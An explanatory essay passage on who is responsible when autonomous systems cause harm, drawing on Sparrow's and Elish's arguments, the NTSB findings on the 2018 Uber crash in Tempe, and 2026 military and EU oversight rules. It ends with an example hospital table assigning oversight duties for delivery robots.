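Matthias didn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face the gap.

Robert Sparrow, who later wrote about minotaur teams, used the problem to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the premise that for a war to be moral, someone must be justly responsible for the deaths it causes. He found nobody who could be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict everything it will choose to do. The commander can't control which target it picks. The weapon itself can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

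The claim about unpredictability is sound, but the condition in Matthias's first step is too strict. A drunk driver can't predict whom she will hit, but we still blame her because she knew she was creating a danger. Similarly, a commander can be at fault without foreseeing a machine's exact action, as long as she knew, or had a duty to find out, that it might do something of that kind. This leaves a smaller gap, made up of harms no careful person would have anticipated.

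### Whether earlier human decisions close the gap

Hepworth and colleagues deny that a responsibility gap exists. People decide to build, approve and deploy every autonomous system, so in their view a chain of responsibility always exists. They are right that these decisions help cause what the system does, and usually right that the people who make them have duties. But it doesn't follow that someone deserves blame, because everyone in the chain may have decided reasonably.

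Suppose the evacuation vehicle breaks down and the casualty dies. If the army knew that dust damaged the engine and sent the vehicle onto a dusty track anyway, whoever approved the journey is at fault. If tests had shown one breakdown in 1,000 journeys, the commander has to explain why she accepted that risk, but she may have been right to. If the breakdown came from a fault that careful testing would have missed, perhaps nobody is to blame.

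Bridges and medicines also fail in ways nobody could have foreseen, and we don't usually think this makes it wrong to use them. With autonomous systems, the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a failure is easier to abuse. An organisation that chooses a machine knowing it is hard to predict has a duty to limit the harm the machine can do, and can't later claim to be surprised that it was unpredictable.

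Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July. Operators reportedly directed the drone to the gas station, and its software then selected the target, apparently propane tanks. If this account is right, the software's choice makes little difference to who is to blame. Sending an armed drone there was already wrong unless the operators had good reason to think the site was a military target.

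The case would be harder if they had sent the drone to find armoured vehicles across 10 square kilometres and it had hit a bus. The broader the task, the less an investigator can learn from the decision to launch about why a particular person died.

Several reasonable decisions can also add up to a bad one. If a designer, a tester, a certifier, a mechanic and a commander each accept a separate 0.5% chance of failure per journey, the vehicle will fail on about 2.5% of journeys (1 − 0.995^5). Each can truthfully say they accepted only a small risk, but nobody decided that a failure on one journey in 40 was acceptable unless one of them had to approve the total.

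### Accountability through the unit

If accountability rests on the whole unit's training, norms and controls, as Hepworth and colleagues propose, investigators in the evacuation story would ask why the commander didn't stop the vehicle, who certified it, and who decided what it should do after a failed message. That is better than asking only about the commander, but the people who wrote the vehicle's software may work for a contractor, outside the unit and its chain of command.

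In an army, collective accountability still falls on an individual, because a commander's position makes her accountable for whatever her unit does, even if she did nothing wrong. This is fair if accountability means that she has to explain what happened, help the victims and see that someone corrects the fault. It would be unfair to punish her just because she holds that position.

Criminal law generally reflects this difference. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. A machine has no criminal intent, so when it kills civilians by mistake, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. She can still be guilty of a crime of her own, such as deliberately using the machine to attack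 civilians.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules that reach beyond individual human intent. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN talks, described this as a matter of dispute. ThePrint reported him as saying that some people want new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps" in humanitarian law, which places its obligations on states and individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when no individual is guilty, so a family may receive compensation without learning whose decision killed their relative.

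Shared responsibility can also leave a known weakness with no one responsible for fixing it. Identification equipment had performed poorly in exercises for years before the Patriot shootdowns, but no organisation made a lasting repair. A unit therefore needs a named person responsible for each of its controls.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, blame often falls on the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where attention focused more on the crews' mistakes than on the systems that helped cause them.

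The operator is easy to blame because she was the last person who could have acted. Recorders may preserve what she did second by second, while the decisions that put her in that position may have been made years earlier, over dozens of meetings. She is also less likely than a manufacturer to have a team of lawyers.

Elish's idea is a warning about how people assign blame, but it doesn't prove any particular operator innocent. Whether an operator is at fault depends on what she knew, what she could do and how long she had to do it. The death of a pedestrian in Arizona is a useful test because investigators answered these questions in detail.

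### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

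The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

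The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. By the end of that second, even full braking couldn't have prevented the collision. In such cases, the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound an alert, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

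Vasquez had been looking down and looked up about a second before impact. She took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked just after. The NTSB found that her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

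The alert came too late to help the operator, but an earlier one might have helped. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and covered about 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds after it first detected Herzberg. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard can stop from that speed in less than 60 metres.

Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off Volvo's automatic braking while the test software was driving, partly to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Company rules banned phone use and cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings for violations.

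The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

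| Party | What it contributed | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Didn't watch the road | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Software | Misclassified Herzberg and reacted too late | None, because it is not a legal person |
| Uber | Designed the delay, switched off the Volvo's braking and supervised operators poorly | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges in 2019; the company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash |

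Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had a clear duty, a working brake and probably enough time, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had asked one person to watch an automated system for hours at a time, which people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. Her fault doesn't reduce the company's, but only she faced a criminal charge.

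The NTSB doesn't determine blame or liability, so its ranking of causes was no basis for deciding who should go to court. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, which is easier with a video of one person looking at a phone than with a series of engineering and staffing decisions. A company that understands this could leave an operator in place mainly to take the blame, although there is no evidence that Uber intended to.

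### The rules in December 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

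That wording may be out of date. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended in September, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text will need to check whether the department has replaced it. In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a US Senate panel had also approved rules on the subject, though that approval alone did not make them law.

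Military doctrine is already moving away from step-by-step approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, describes April 2026 targeting guidance that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the guidance describes a possible future and the official was talking about current practice. But a person responsible for monitoring and stopping a fast system may not have enough time to stop it.

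The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which doesn't specify when a person has to exercise that control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether someone could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Turkey's delegation took a permissive view, stating in a UN transcript that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. On this reading, a commander who sets good limits before launch may have done enough, which is close to what Hepworth and colleagues want.

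The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Omitting traceability matters most for accountability, because without records an investigator may not be able to establish who knew about a danger.

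In November, a conference of the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus. Its defence industry minister said that people must keep responsibility and accountability for decisions to use force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. For now, the UN phrase is not a treaty obligation, and states remain bound by existing humanitarian law.

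The European Union's AI Act, which sets civilian rules, is more specific. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for an overseer to react.

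These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety rules, including many medical devices. Software that detects growths during a colonoscopy would probably fall under the later date. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the evacuation vehicle.

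### What a leader can settle beforehand

A leader can name an owner for each duty without waiting for these rules, and check that the owner has the authority and time to carry it out. The hospital might decide the following for its delivery robots.

| Duty | Owner | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Chief pharmacist | May forbid the robots to carry certain medicines | Before service begins and before each software update |
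| Approve use | Medical director | May keep the robots out of service | Until the test results, including combined failures, are in |
| Monitor | Technician on duty | Can see every robot and call for help | No other work that takes him away from the screen |
| Stop | Any nurse or technician | May stop a robot without permission | Enough warning to reach the button before harm occurs |

The medical director approves the total risk, so she can't defend herself by saying that each part seemed safe. Each owner needs a deputy to cover illness and holidays. Nobody should face a penalty for stopping a robot that turns out to have been working properly, or staff will hesitate to stop one that is malfunctioning.

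It also matters which decisions people have to sign for. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on defences against drones gives each approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a route for escalating disputes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. This is a good way to keep requests from getting lost between offices, but a hospital that copied it should require signatures for approvals too, because a manager who has to justify only refusals has a reason to approve.

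Records should show which version of the software the hospital approved, what limits applied, what each person's screen displayed and who received any warning. If the records in the wrong-dose case show that a manager learned in March that the printer and the robot shared a network, and put off the repair to save money, the manager is probably more to blame than the nurse, who made the check the hospital had assigned her. If nobody had reported the shared network, investigators would have to ask whether it was anyone's job to look for it. The hospital should also use the records to correct faults, because staff may stop reporting near misses if they expect the records to be used only for punishment.

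The Pentagon's September 2026 rules for AI-assisted programming hold developers fully accountable for code that AI generates, require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and require teams to record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules are clear, but they could turn a developer into a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. If an agent writes 3,000 lines a day and she can properly review 200 an hour, she needs 15 hours to check a day's output. Her manager then has to slow the agent down, add reviewers or accept some of the responsibility for what she misses.

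The hospital can do the same calculation for its technician. If he watches 12 robots and needs 30 seconds to check each one, every robot goes unwatched for five and a half minutes at a time. The hospital can't fairly blame him for missing a robot that blocked a fire door for four minutes. The medical director would have to give him fewer robots or install an alarm, and she should decide which before she signs the approval.
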